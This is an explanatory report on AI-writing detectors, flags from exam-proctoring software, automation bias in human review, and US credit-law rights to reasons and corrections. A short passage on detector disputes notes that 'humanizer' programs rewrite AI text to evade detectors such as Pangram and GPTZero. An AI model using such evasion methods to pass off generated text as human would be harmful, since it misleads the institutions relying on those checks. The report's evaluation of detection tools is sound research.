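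Other detectors learn the difference between human and AI writing from examples. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) built several of these in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They took 3,164 abstracts of scientific papers from before ChatGPT, paired each with an AI rewrite, and trained a small language model to tell the originals from the rewrites. Then they ran it on human-written abstracts it hadn't seen in training and set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of them. A detector's advertised false positive rate comes from this last step, and it holds only for writing that resembles the text used to set the threshold.

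Pangram, a commercial detector, also learns from examples. Its makers repeatedly look for human texts that it mistakes for AI writing and train it on those, which they say pushes its false positive rate towards zero.

An instructor can reject a bad text match in a minute by comparing the two texts, but has nothing to check an AI detector's score against. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026), written to discourage the Canadian university's staff from using detectors, makes this one of its main objections. A university therefore has only the detector's error rates to rely on, so somebody needs to have measured them properly.

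### Turnitin turns on its detector

Turnitin launched its AI-writing detector on April 4, 2023, about four months after ChatGPT came out. A few weeks earlier, Chechitelli, the company's chief product officer, had told customers in *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* that the false positive rate was under 1%. Chechitelli said that if Turnitin reported AI writing, "we're very sure there is", but that the instructor would have to make the decision.

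Universities had almost no chance to test Turnitin's AI detector before its release. According to Vanderbilt's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector*, Turnitin enabled the detector for customers with less than 24 hours' notice and at first gave them no way to switch it off. It also didn't explain how the detector worked, beyond saying that it looked for patterns common in AI writing.

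Turnitin's detector processed 38.5 million papers in its first six weeks. The company then qualified its claim, the trade magazine Campus Technology reported. Chechitelli said real-world use was giving different results from the company's lab tests. False positives were more common when the detector found less than 20% AI writing, so Turnitin marked those scores with an asterisk and, a year later, stopped showing them. False positives were also more common in the first and last few sentences of a paper, and Turnitin changed how it counted those sentences. It raised the minimum length from 150 words to 300 because the detector did worse on short texts.

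Turnitin also ran the detector on 800,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT, a far bigger sample than any independent researcher has used. It said the false positive rate was still under 1%, but now only for papers scoring above 20%. These corrections were sensible, but Turnitin made them when instructors were already acting on the scores.

Vanderbilt switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022 and estimated that, at a 1% false positive rate, the detector could have wrongly labelled around 750 of them. Nearly all of those papers predated ChatGPT, so it was reasonable to treat them as honest. However, the 1% was Turnitin's own figure. Vanderbilt said it had spent several months using and testing the detector, but it did not include any results in its statement. The true number could have been lower, since Turnitin claimed a rate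 under 1%, or higher, since that rate left out the less reliable low scores. The estimate also doesn't cover how many cheating students the detector would have caught. Vanderbilt did show that a seemingly negligible error rate can affect hundreds of students, and many other universities later gave up the detector too.

### What the first independent tests found

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

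The researchers suspected that predictable wording was causing the flags. When they had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average share flagged fell to 12%, and when they had it simplify the American essays, the average rose to 57%. This is good evidence that they were right about the cause. It also means, absurdly, that the TOEFL essays were less likely to be flagged after an AI system had actually worked on them.

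The samples were small, and the two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' first language. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The study therefore shows that detectors can perform badly on one group of honest writers while looking accurate on another, but 61% isn't an estimate of how detectors perform today.

In *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023) tested 14 detectors, including Turnitin's, on human writing, machine-translated human writing, and ChatGPT's writing, some of it edited or paraphrased. They called the detectors "neither accurate nor reliable", though the errors were mostly AI text classified as human. According to Mount Royal's advisory, none of the 14 reached 80% accuracy. The advisory also cites a 2024 test by Perkins and colleagues, in which Turnitin's accuracy on AI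 text fell from 50% to 8% after simple changes such as adding spelling mistakes.

The two studies used different texts, so one could find too many accusations and the other too few. A detector that responds to predictable wording will make both mistakes, because it flags an honest writer with a small vocabulary and passes an AI text that someone has edited to make its wording less predictable.

### Better detectors, and practised readers

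Some commercial detectors have done much better in more recent tests. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used 1,992 human-written passages, including news articles, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four AI models write counterparts. Epoch AI used passages by 99 published authors. It had AI models imitate each author's style on a subject the model chose, then write a second piece on the same subject from a short request, with no author to imitate. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* used research abstracts, which an AI model lightly rewrote or replaced. Nakajima and Mizuno collected rewrites by 23 AI models. They tested their own detectors and also sent some of the rewrites to Pangram.

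*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested people as well as software. Readers judged articles in batches of 60, half of them written by AI. Four readers who rarely or never used AI for writing did little better than chance. They caught 57% of the AI articles and mislabeled about half of the human-written ones as AI, yet they felt confident. Five readers who often used AI for writing did far better, and their majority vote was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles.

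| Test | Human-written texts | Wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 150 newspaper and magazine articles | Pangram 2%, GPTZero 0.7%, readers' vote 0% | Pangram 2%, GPTZero 15%, readers' vote 0.7% |
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages from before 2020 | Pangram close to 0% | Pangram close to 0% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages from before 2022 | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0%, Originality.ai 4% | 0–1% after a short request, 10–18% when imitating an author |
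| *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* | 306 abstracts from 2013–15 | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0% | Pangram 19%, GPTZero 44%; at least 96% for both after disguising software |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 abstracts from 2009–18 | Pangram 0.02% | Pangram 6.5% to 80%, depending on the AI model |

The column of wrong flags suggests that detectors can do much better than guesswork. Pangram, for example, has rarely flagged writing from before ChatGPT, but error rates vary widely between detectors. Jabarian and Imas also tested a free detector built to recognise GPT-2's writing, and BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of their study, reports that free detectors of this kind flagged up to 78% of human text.

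Experienced readers can match the best software, but they're expensive. Russell and colleagues paid $2 per reading, so having five readers vote on each of Vanderbilt's 75,000 papers would have cost $750,000. Relying on a single reader is risky, since one of the five experts caught only 59% of the AI articles. The result for inexperienced readers matters more to most universities. An instructor who seldom writes with AI, and who reads a flagged essay to see whether it "sounds like" AI, may add confidence to the judgment without making it more accurate.

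### What remains disputed

None of the tests in the table included Turnitin's detector, which many universities already have. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, published by Turnitin's competitor Pangram, cites a Turnitin white paper that puts Turnitin's false positive rate at 0.51%. It gives Pangram's own rate as 0.004%. Both figures come from the companies that sell the products. Mount Royal's advisory of August 2026 relies mainly on tests from 2023 and 2024, which are out of date for detectors in general but may be the best independent evidence the university had on Turnitin. The newer tests don't repeat Liang's comparison of native and non-native writers, so they don't show whether the gap between the two groups has closed.

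Researchers also disagree about how well detectors catch disguised AI text. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught nearly all AI text that had been run through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to get past detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that a different humanizer evaded both Pangram and GPTZero almost every time. Both results may be right, since the humanizers and the versions of Pangram differed. A university can't control which humanizer its students use, so it should probably plan for the worse result.

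There is also no agreement on whether flagging human writing that AI has polished counts as a false positive. When *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* gave an AI model only an abstract and asked it to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. All of these flags would be mistakes at a university that allows polishing, but correct at one that bans it. The prompt also asked the model to make the prose sound more human, so students who only use AI to correct their grammar might be flagged less often.

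The same study found that Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but only 2% of those in chemistry. It attributes the gap partly to long, academic words, which it says raise the score. But neither detector flagged any abstracts from 2013 to 2015, including 74 in theology. A simpler explanation may therefore be that theologians now use AI more than chemists do, though nobody knows how the recent abstracts were written.

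*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 recent newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI. The two tools disagreed on 118 articles, and Pangram labelled 108 of those as AI while GPTZero labelled them as human. Pangram's record on older writing makes it more likely that GPTZero missed AI writing in those 108 articles, but nobody can confirm this.

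### What a buyer can check

A university can start with essays its students wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, much as *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* used old applications.

Testing a detector's false positive rate takes a lot of essays. If the true rate is *r*, the chance that the detector flags none of *n* honest essays is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *r* is 3/*n*. So a detector that flags none of them could still have a rate of up to about 3/*n*. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false positives for Pangram or GPTZero in 200 human texts, which is consistent with a rate of 1.5%, or about 1,100 wrong flags in 75,000 honest papers. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, a university needs about 3,000 honest essays with no flags.

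A university should also work out a student's risk of being wrongly flagged over a whole degree. At a false positive rate of 1%, a student who submits 40 honest papers has about a 33% chance of at least one wrong flag, if the errors are independent. If the errors fall mostly on certain writers, fewer students are wrongly flagged, but those students are flagged repeatedly.

A university needs separate error rates for groups such as second-language writers, and a large sample from each group. If a detector flags none of 50 human-written essays, its false-positive rate could still be 6%. Running a second detector may not help these students much. In Liang's study, all seven detectors flagged the same 18 of 91 TOEFL essays. If their errors were independent, all seven would be expected to agree on about three at most.

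To test a detector on edited text, a university first has to decide what help it allows. It can then have AI systems correct, translate or polish old essays and see which ones the detector flags. It should also try AI-written essays that someone has paraphrased or put through a humanizer. Jabarian and Imas suggest choosing the highest acceptable false positive rate in advance, setting each detector's threshold to meet it, and then comparing how much AI text each one misses.

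Test results for AI-writing detectors can become outdated when companies release new models. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on each company's earlier AI models and tested them on its next one. Most still caught over 85% of the AI-rewritten abstracts, but detection fell to 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 4% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Training only on new models doesn't solve the problem, because detectors trained on the latest OpenAI models missed almost all the rewrites by the older GPT-4. Using 23 detectors together, one for each AI model, caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 12% of the abstracts that AI had not rewritten.

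A university therefore has to repeat its tests, including on text from older models, when a major AI model comes out. Nakajima and Mizuno found that detectors failed most often where a new model's vocabulary differed most from that of earlier models, so comparing word frequencies could give an early warning. The detector can change too. On September 30, 2026, before their paper came out, Pangram retired the version Nakajima and Mizuno had tested.

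## Whether people really reviewed the flags from exam-proctoring software

A university can test its exam-proctoring software to learn how often it makes mistakes, but the test won't show which new flags are wrong, so someone has to review each flag before a student loses marks. Companies that sell the software usually tell their customers to do this, but for years there was little evidence of whether they did. A vendor and a team of university auditors later counted the reviews and found that where individual instructors were responsible for them, most flags had gone unexamined.

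### Before and during the campus closures

Automated proctoring started with distance courses. The University of British Columbia (UBC) tried Proctorio in four of them in 2018, and *Technology Evaluation Report* (Englund, 2018) includes interviews with the instructors. Some of their students had to drive three hours to sit a supervised exam, and some earlier students had paid other people to write their assessments. With Proctorio, students could sit the exam at home after showing photo identification to the webcam.

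The instructors' biggest complaint was about the flags. Proctorio often reported very high suspicion, sometimes for most of the class, but when instructors watched the recordings, they saw people fidgeting and found no cheating. Although the flags were nearly useless, all four instructors gave Proctorio 4 out of 5 for meeting their requirements, because they valued the identity check, the limits on copying and printing, and having a recording to consult.

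ProctorU, which mainly provided live human proctors by webcam, also launched an automated service, ProctorU Auto, according to Biometric Update. Demand for remote proctoring jumped when campuses closed in spring 2020. That April, 54% of institutions polled by Educause, a non-profit for university technology, were using remote proctoring and another 23% were planning or considering it, Inside Higher Ed reported. ProctorU later told US senators it had proctored about 6.3 million exams during the pandemic, and Proctorio reported 20 million, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Linkletter, a critic whom Proctorio has been suing since 2020, writes in *Remote Proctoring Through an Ethical Lens* (2025) that more than 50,000 students at UBC alone had to use Proctorio. UBC banned the software in March 2021, with a few exceptions, though other universities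 kept automated proctoring after the pandemic.

### From a recording to a suspicion level

*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) describes how Proctorio calculates its suspicion level. The software records the student's webcam, microphone and computer activity, then measures things like head and eye movement, noise, extra faces, copying and pasting, and time out of the room. The instructor gives each measure a weight, which can be zero. The software also compares each student with the group average and counts "abnormalities", such as an unusually short exam. The instructor can switch each kind of abnormality on or off.

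The result is a level from 0 to 100 and a count of abnormalities. By default, a level up to 35 is low, 36 to 59 medium, and 60 or more high. An abnormality only means that the student differed from the others, so finishing very slowly can count against a student as much as finishing very fast.

The weights make a big difference. In an experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, one student's recording got 36 on the default settings. When the researchers tripled the weight on noise and counted unusual noise as an abnormality, the same recording got 62, moving it from the bottom of the medium band into the high one. Instructors can change these settings after the exam.

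Vendors said the decision stayed with the institution. Proctorio told the senators that exam administrators were both able and obliged to analyse the evidence themselves. This division of labour makes sense because the institution sets the rules, and looking down at notes can be cheating in one exam but normal in another.

The arrangement also suits the vendors. Shea Swauger, a librarian at the University of Colorado Denver, said it was their main way of "sidestepping accountability" for discrimination, according to McKenzie's *Are colleges checking AI's work in remote exam proctoring?* (2021). EFF objected that companies can't advertise software that detects cheating and then blame schools when it is wrong. If schools really checked the flags, the vendors would have a decent answer to both critics.

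### How many flags anyone looked at

ProctorU (2021) announced in May that schools and testing authorities had reviewed only about 11% of the sessions its software flagged. Inside Higher Ed reported this as about 10% of faculty members reviewing the video, which is a different claim, since most instructors might have checked a few flags each. McFarland (2021), the company's chief executive, wrote in *AI-only proctoring is risky and doesn't work* that 11% of all recorded sessions were reviewed. ProctorU didn't publish the data, so it isn't clear which version is right, but review was rare in all three.

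The evidence from the University of Iowa is better because it comes from auditors who had no product to sell. They examined online courses from autumn 2019. The university's distance-education office had offered to review Proctorio's alerts for instructors, but 73% of instructors had declined. Where instructors had declined, only 14% of alerts were reviewed, according to Miller (2020) in *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online*, compared with more than 90% where the office did the reviewing.

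News reports later gave this figure as "14% of faculty", which confuses alerts with instructors and leaves out the courses where review worked. If every instructor had about the same number of alerts, instructors across the university reviewed roughly 35% of all alerts (0.73 × 14% + 0.27 × 90%). The audit covered a term before the pandemic, so the rush to online teaching can't explain the result.

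An instructor who doesn't watch the video can either ignore the flag or punish the student anyway. The Iowa auditors worried that instructors who ignored flags might let cheating go undetected. EFF concluded that instructors were punishing students based on flags alone, perhaps in most cases. The figures from ProctorU and Iowa can't support that conclusion because they don't include penalties. Swauger thought some institutions used proctoring as a deterrent and rarely disciplined anyone, while others acted on reports without checking them.

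Official misconduct records may not show whether people reviewed the flags either. At the University of Louisville, instructors had cited proctoring software in only three reported cases, always as supporting evidence and never as the main evidence. But instructors told researchers there that they often identified cheating through the software and rarely reported those cases to the college. Nobody counted any penalties the instructors may have imposed themselves.

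Lack of time is the obvious reason for so little review. ProctorU estimated that reviewing a 60-minute exam for a class of 150 could take nine hours, or 3.6 minutes per student. That is enough time to watch only 6% of the footage at normal speed.

A department running ten courses of this size, each with three proctored exams a term, would need 270 hours of reviewing per term. That is nearly seven full-time weeks for one person, and twice that if a second person had to confirm each finding. The department could save time by checking only the most suspicious sessions, but it would miss any cheating in the others. In the Louisville courses, the software rated 18% of students as medium or high priority for review, which would be 27 in a class of 150. Spending 3.6 minutes on each would take about an hour and 40 minutes, while watching their recordings in full would take 27 hours.

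### ProctorU stops selling AI-only proctoring

ProctorU also announced that it would stop selling proctoring that relied on software alone. Higher Ed Dive reported that the software would keep flagging sessions, but one of the company's trained proctors and a second person would have to verify suspicious behaviour before the instructor received a report. The instructor would still make the final decision. ProctorU's founder, Jarrod Morgan, said a person can tell whether a student is asking someone about the exam or talking to a four-year-old who wants a drink of water.

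Jodi Feeney, chief operating officer of ProctorU's competitor Respondus, doubted that ProctorU had ever wanted cheap software to take business from its "lucrative" human proctoring service. She told McKenzie that a typical university paid less than 25 cents a session for Respondus's automated product, while live proctoring often cost $25 an exam. Swauger called ProctorU's decision to abandon automated proctoring "ethics-washing". Young (2021) reports in *Amid Objections to Automated Proctoring, One Company Abandons the Practice* that Proctorio's spokesperson argued that live human proctors invade students' privacy more than software does.

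Feeney is probably right that ProctorU had a commercial motive, but that doesn't make its figures wrong. Iowa's auditors had already found the same neglect with a different company's software. ProctorU's solution is more doubtful, because Iowa had achieved a review rate of over 90% with its own staff. The Iowa Board of Regents' *Internal Audit Reports Issued* (2020) recommended procedures for reviewing alerts consistently, and the university responded by making central review the default.

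McFarland wrote that using a proctor cut the number of incidents reaching instructors by 85%, but ProctorU gave no evidence that the proctors were discarding only false flags and not some real cheating too. McFarland also expected instructors to pay more attention to a flag that a trained person had approved, while EFF feared that instructors would trust the company more and check even less.

### What reviewers could see

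Bergmans and colleagues tested both the software and its reviewers. Thirty computer-science students at Twente took a mock exam under Proctorio. The researchers asked six to cheat, five to act nervous and 19 to behave normally. Six staff members who didn't know the students' roles then reviewed the recordings, with one reviewer per recording. They were supposed to watch a recording in full if its suspicion level was above 30, check only the peaks if it was between 21 and 30, and spot-check it if it was lower.

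Proctorio flagged none of the six students who cheated and none of the 24 honest students, including the nervous ones. The lack of false alarms is weak evidence of accuracy, since no student's suspicion level rose above 51 on the default settings. The reviewers caught one of the cheats and wrongly suspected one honest student. At UBC, the same product had alarmed instructors about most of a class, possibly because they had chosen more sensitive settings.

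The researchers, who knew which students had cheated, then adjusted the settings separately for each of the six cheaters. For three of them, no combination of settings produced a suspicion level in the top 20%. Better settings wouldn't have identified those three, because their recordings didn't contain enough evidence of cheating.

The reviewers had trouble too, because laptop cameras don't show what a student is doing below the chest and the room scans were often blurry. They also found watching whole recordings so boring that they all gave up and clicked through the highlights the software had picked out.

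The sample of six cheats is tiny, so software that catches 39% of such students would still miss all six about one time in 20. These students also knew a lot about computers, could compare plans with each other, and had been told to focus on technical methods. Proctorio's spokesperson reasonably directed Motherboard to larger studies covering more subjects. The experiment shows that capable students can get past both the software and a reviewer, but it doesn't show how often ordinary students do.

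Bergmans and colleagues compare proctoring to a placebo because it can deter students as long as they believe in it. They cite a study by Dendir and Maxwell in which average scores in two online courses fell by 10% to 20% after the university introduced Respondus Monitor, perhaps because students had been cheating before. Another study they cite attributes lower scores under webcam proctoring to anxiety. If a university wants deterrence, it loses little by ignoring the flags until students find out. McFarland thought they found out quickly, since an instructor who returns marks the next morning can't have watched 150 recordings.

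The other important study used real exams. Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022), in *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, collected Respondus Monitor's reports on 357 students in four large science courses at Louisville in autumn 2020. They sorted the students into three groups by skin tone, using the photograph each student took at the start of the exam.

| Skin tone | Students | Average flags per exam | Share of exam time flagged | Share of exam time with face detected |
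|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | 41 | 6.07 | 7.6% | 78% |
| Medium | 187 | 1.91 | 3.3% | 87% |
| Lighter | 129 | 1.19 | 1.6% | 92% |

Students with darker skin got about five times as many flags as those with lighter skin. Much of the gap came from the software failing to detect their faces and marking them as "missing from frame". To see whether behaviour could explain the gap, the researchers watched the 298 students' videos that were still available. They found possible cheating by 12 students, none of them black, and no significant difference between groups in how often students moved out of view. Students with darker or medium skin were a little more likely to have the light behind or beside them, but the researchers thought this difference was too small to explain the gap.

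The study covers one version of one product, with only 41 students in the darker group. But Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022), in *Watching the watchers*, also found that proctoring software flagged some skin tones more readily. Careful review can stop these flags from becoming penalties, but it can't make them fair, because an instructor who checks every flag will still spend more time watching darker-skinned students. Swauger worried that repeated alerts about the same students would make instructors suspicious of them even if no case was proved.

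The software also did badly at prioritising videos for review. It gave a low priority to eight of the 12 possible cheats and to 82% of all students. Being a possible cheat therefore made little difference to the rating, though 12 cases are too few for the exact figures to mean much. An instructor who reviewed only the medium and high priorities would have watched 65 students and missed two-thirds of the suspicious behaviour that the researchers found.

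### The California bar exam

In October 2020 California held its bar exam, the test for a licence to practise law, online for the first time, using software from ExamSoft. The State Bar disclosed figures at each stage, so the flags can be traced from the software to a final decision.

| Stage | Candidates | Share of those online |
|---|---|---|
| Took the exam online | 8,920 | 100% |
| Flagged for review | 3,190 | 36% |
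| Received a violation notice | 432 | 4.8% |
| Violation upheld by 8 January 2021 | 47 | 0.5% |

The State Bar upheld 1.5% of the flags, excluding six cases that were still pending according to ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations, California had many*. For every violation it confirmed, it had flagged about 67 other people.

Even 1.5% is a high estimate of cheating, because the 47 violations included having food or drink in the room, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* (2021). But the State Bar required clear and convincing evidence to uphold a notice, so some of the people it cleared may have cheated. Nobody knows how many cheaters the software failed to flag.

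The State Bar and the candidates' lawyers disagree about when a person first looked at the recordings. The State Bar said that its staff reviewed the flagged videos before it sent notices, and that managers then reviewed the recipients' cases. Erin Joyce, a lawyer for some of the candidates, said the notices went out without human review, to speed things up. The reduction from 3,190 flags to 432 notices suggests that somebody checked. But the State Bar then dropped 379 of the 432 cases, so any first check must have been quick or based on a much lower standard of proof.

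The notices harmed test takers even when no penalty followed. Possible penalties included a score of zero and a mark against them in the character assessment that would-be lawyers must pass. ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review* reports that Reginald Dulaney's laptop crashed during the first essay. He said he phoned the State Bar and ExamSoft for help, and he later received a notice for using an electronic device during the test. The recording could show that he was on the phone, but a reviewer would also have needed to know whom he was calling.

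Other states sent far fewer notices. New York had 5,150 online candidates and investigated 13 of them. Texas had 1,116 candidates and sent fewer than 20 notices. Florida's staff reviewed every flagged video before deciding which few needed an inquiry. These numbers suggest that a candidate's chance of being accused depended heavily on what officials did with the flags. Because each state set its own rules, the numbers don't show that Californians cheated more or that California's software was worse.

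### Automation bias and rules that require a person

Psychologists were studying how people supervise machines long before online exams existed. *Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the research and describes two errors that result from this bias. People make an error of commission when they follow bad advice, such as if an instructor failed a student because the software flagged a barking dog. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

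There was a real danger that reviewers would miss cheating the software rated as less suspicious. Three of the six Twente cheats had suspicion levels too low for a full viewing. Some universities made this kind of selective review their policy. *F.A.Q. – Online Proctoring*, a Dutch university's page for students, explains that reviewers look only at the moments the software has marked as abnormal. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues more generally that a system can redirect people's attention and confidence even if they keep the formal power to decide.

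The effort that reviewing takes also matters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. An instructor has to watch video to reject a flag properly, but can accept or ignore it without any extra work. People who must approve an AI agent's actions one after another are similarly tempted to skip the checking.

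Automation bias isn't overwhelming, though. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answer. On the AI's advice, one group switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and the other 3.9%. Participants had given an answer before seeing the advice, which *Trusting the Tool* lists as a way to reduce over-reliance. To do the same in proctoring, reviewers would have to watch each recording without the flags, which would again take 150 hours for a class of 150.

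People can also rely on a machine too little, often because it raises false alarms. This seems closer to what happened in Iowa, where instructors left most alerts alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who changed their decisions to match a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back towards their old habits. So requiring a person to review each flag doesn't guarantee much, since that person may agree too readily or stop looking.

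Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that these policies can make matters worse. When people worry that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair, the government promises that an official will check its output. The official can't reliably catch the errors, but the promise makes the algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and the agency can blame the official if something goes wrong. The argument also fits the proctoring vendors well, because they answered complaints about false flags by pointing to instructors, most of whom weren't reviewing the flags.

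*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds a difficulty that will grow as software improves. Institutions tend to use AI for tasks it does very well, so its remaining mistakes are hard for a person to spot. The bar exam was an easier case, because the software was wrong so often, and so obviously, that California's reviewers had no trouble throwing out nearly all of its flags. Green's claim that people can't correct an algorithm is therefore too strong if it's meant to cover every tool.

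### What reviewers need

One could reply to Green that review works if reviewers have enough time, evidence besides the flag, and the authority to overrule it. The proctoring cases partly support this.

Having time to review alerts made the clearest difference. At Iowa, a central office reviewed more than 90% of its alerts, while instructors working alone reviewed 14%. The instructors who accepted help may have differed from those who refused it, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The audit didn't measure whether the reviewers were right.

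Instructors at Iowa were free to dismiss any flag, but without time to review the flags, they mostly didn't look at them. It may help if the person who first suspects a student doesn't also reach the verdict. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Online Proctoring* describes a process in which reviewers only report possible fraud, and an examination board investigates and decides.

Evidence is the hardest of the three to provide. A proctoring video is better evidence than an AI-writing detector's score because a reviewer can see what triggered the flag, such as a dog or a child. This helps reviewers clear students, but video is much less useful for catching cheaters, as Twente's reviewers found. It also doesn't show why a student looked away or picked up a phone. To find out, a reviewer has to ask the student, preferably before sending a notice that threatens their career.

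For spring 2022, Wichita State University listed automated proctoring by the company Examity at $3.75 per test, or $5.75 if a person audited the recording. At that $2 difference, checking all 4,500 exam sessions in a term would cost the hypothetical department $9,000. A university that paid Respondus 25 cents a session would spend eight times as much on checking the flags as on producing them.

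## How borrowers gained rights to reasons and corrections

The person being judged often knows something a reviewer can't see, such as whom a bar candidate was phoning during the exam. American credit law lets that person help catch mistakes. A lender that refuses an applicant must give its reasons, and the applicant can inspect the records behind the decision and dispute them. These rights have led to many corrections, but the applicant does most of the work, and mistakes in one person's record are much easier to correct than mistakes in the scoring.

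### Two laws with different jobs

In 1968 Harry Jordan, who ran a credit bureau in California, told a House subcommittee that his company could retrieve any of its 20 million computerized files in two minutes. Kiviat writes that members thought he was joking. Two years later Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which regulates what bureaus and their customers do with such files.

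Congress has since extended the Act. Anyone who turns a person down because of a credit report must now give them the name, address and phone number of the bureau that supplied it. This applies to landlords, employers and insurers as well as lenders, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). The person then has 60 days to ask the bureau for a free copy of their file. But the FCRA doesn't require anyone to give reasons for a refusal, as the National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents people on low incomes, told members of Congress. A lender that used a credit score must disclose it, along with the main factors that lowered it, but those factors don't necessarily explain the refusal.

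The right to reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which only lenders have to follow. A lender that refuses credit, closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit must send an adverse action notice that gives its specific reasons or tells the customer how to get them.

Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, requires a lender to name the factors it actually scored, even if their connection with credit is unclear. The official commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example. A lender can't simply write that an applicant scored too low or didn't meet its internal standards, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

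*Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), guidance from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes the purposes of the notice. Requiring lenders to explain their decisions was meant to make them less likely to discriminate. It would also help refused applicants learn how to improve their credit and let them correct any wrong information the lender had relied on.

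### One refused application

Suppose Dana applies for a car loan. The lender's scorecard gives her 145 points, and she needs 195. The table shows her points for each factor, the maximum for that factor, and the average among applicants who only just passed. All the figures are invented.

| Factor | Dana | Maximum | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 15 | 75 | 55 |
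| Share of credit limits in use | 30 | 70 | 45 |
| Age of oldest account | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| Recent applications for credit | 40 | 50 | 35 |
| Time in current job | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| Total | 145 | 310 | 200 |

To find its reasons, the lender looks for the factors on which Dana lost the most points. Compared with the maximum, she lost 60 points on late payments, 50 on the age of her oldest account and 40 on credit use. Compared with people who just passed, she lost 40 on late payments, 15 on credit use and 10 on the age of her oldest account. Late payments come first either way, but if the lender gives only two reasons, the second depends on the comparison. This matters to Dana because she can pay down her balances but can only wait for her credit history to lengthen. Under the commentary on Regulation B, a lender may compare her with people who just passed or with all applicants, so two lenders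 with the same scorecard could give her different reasons.

Dana has always paid on time, so the first reason surprises her. She asks the bureau for her file and finds late payments on a credit card that belongs to someone with a similar name. She disputes them, and the bureau usually has 30 days to reinvestigate. It passes the dispute to the card issuer, the "furnisher" of the information, which checks its records and replies. The bureau must correct or delete anything that turns out to be wrong or that it can't verify.

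Without the late payments, Dana would have 205 points, enough for the loan. But the lender has no duty to reopen her application, so she has to apply again. If the card issuer had insisted that the card was hers, the late payments would have stayed in her file. She could then have added a short statement giving her side, complained to the CFPB or sued.

### Reasons from complex models

With a scorecard, a lender can see how many points an applicant lost for each factor, because every answer has a fixed number of points. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor may depend on the others. In an invented model, a late payment alone lowers the score by 10 points and a short credit history alone lowers it by 20, but the two together lower it by 80. High balances always lower it by 40. An applicant with all three problems loses 120 points, and there are several ways to divide that loss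 among them.

| Factor | Cost if it were the only problem | Gain from fixing it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 20 | 70 | 45 |
| High balances | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Late payment | 10 | 60 | 35 |

Many explanation programs use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It adds the problems one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one lowers the score. Usefully, its figures add up to the 120 points lost. But a lender that used it to choose two reasons would leave out the late payment, even though removing the late payment would raise this applicant's score more than clearing her balances would. If the late payment were an error, as in Dana's case, the notice would direct her to the wrong part of her file.

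Lending models can have hundreds of inputs, and the programs used to explain them often only approximate what they do. The CFPB warned in 2022 that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of these approximations, which may not be possible for the most opaque models. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026), by the American research organisation FinRegLab, also includes testing whether an explanation technique is reliable in the lender's own setting.

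### What American regulators require now

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB said that lenders may not use a model too complex for them to give accurate reasons for a refusal, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. In a second circular, in 2023, it stressed that the reasons must be specific, because applicants may not expect a lender to use data from outside their application or credit file.

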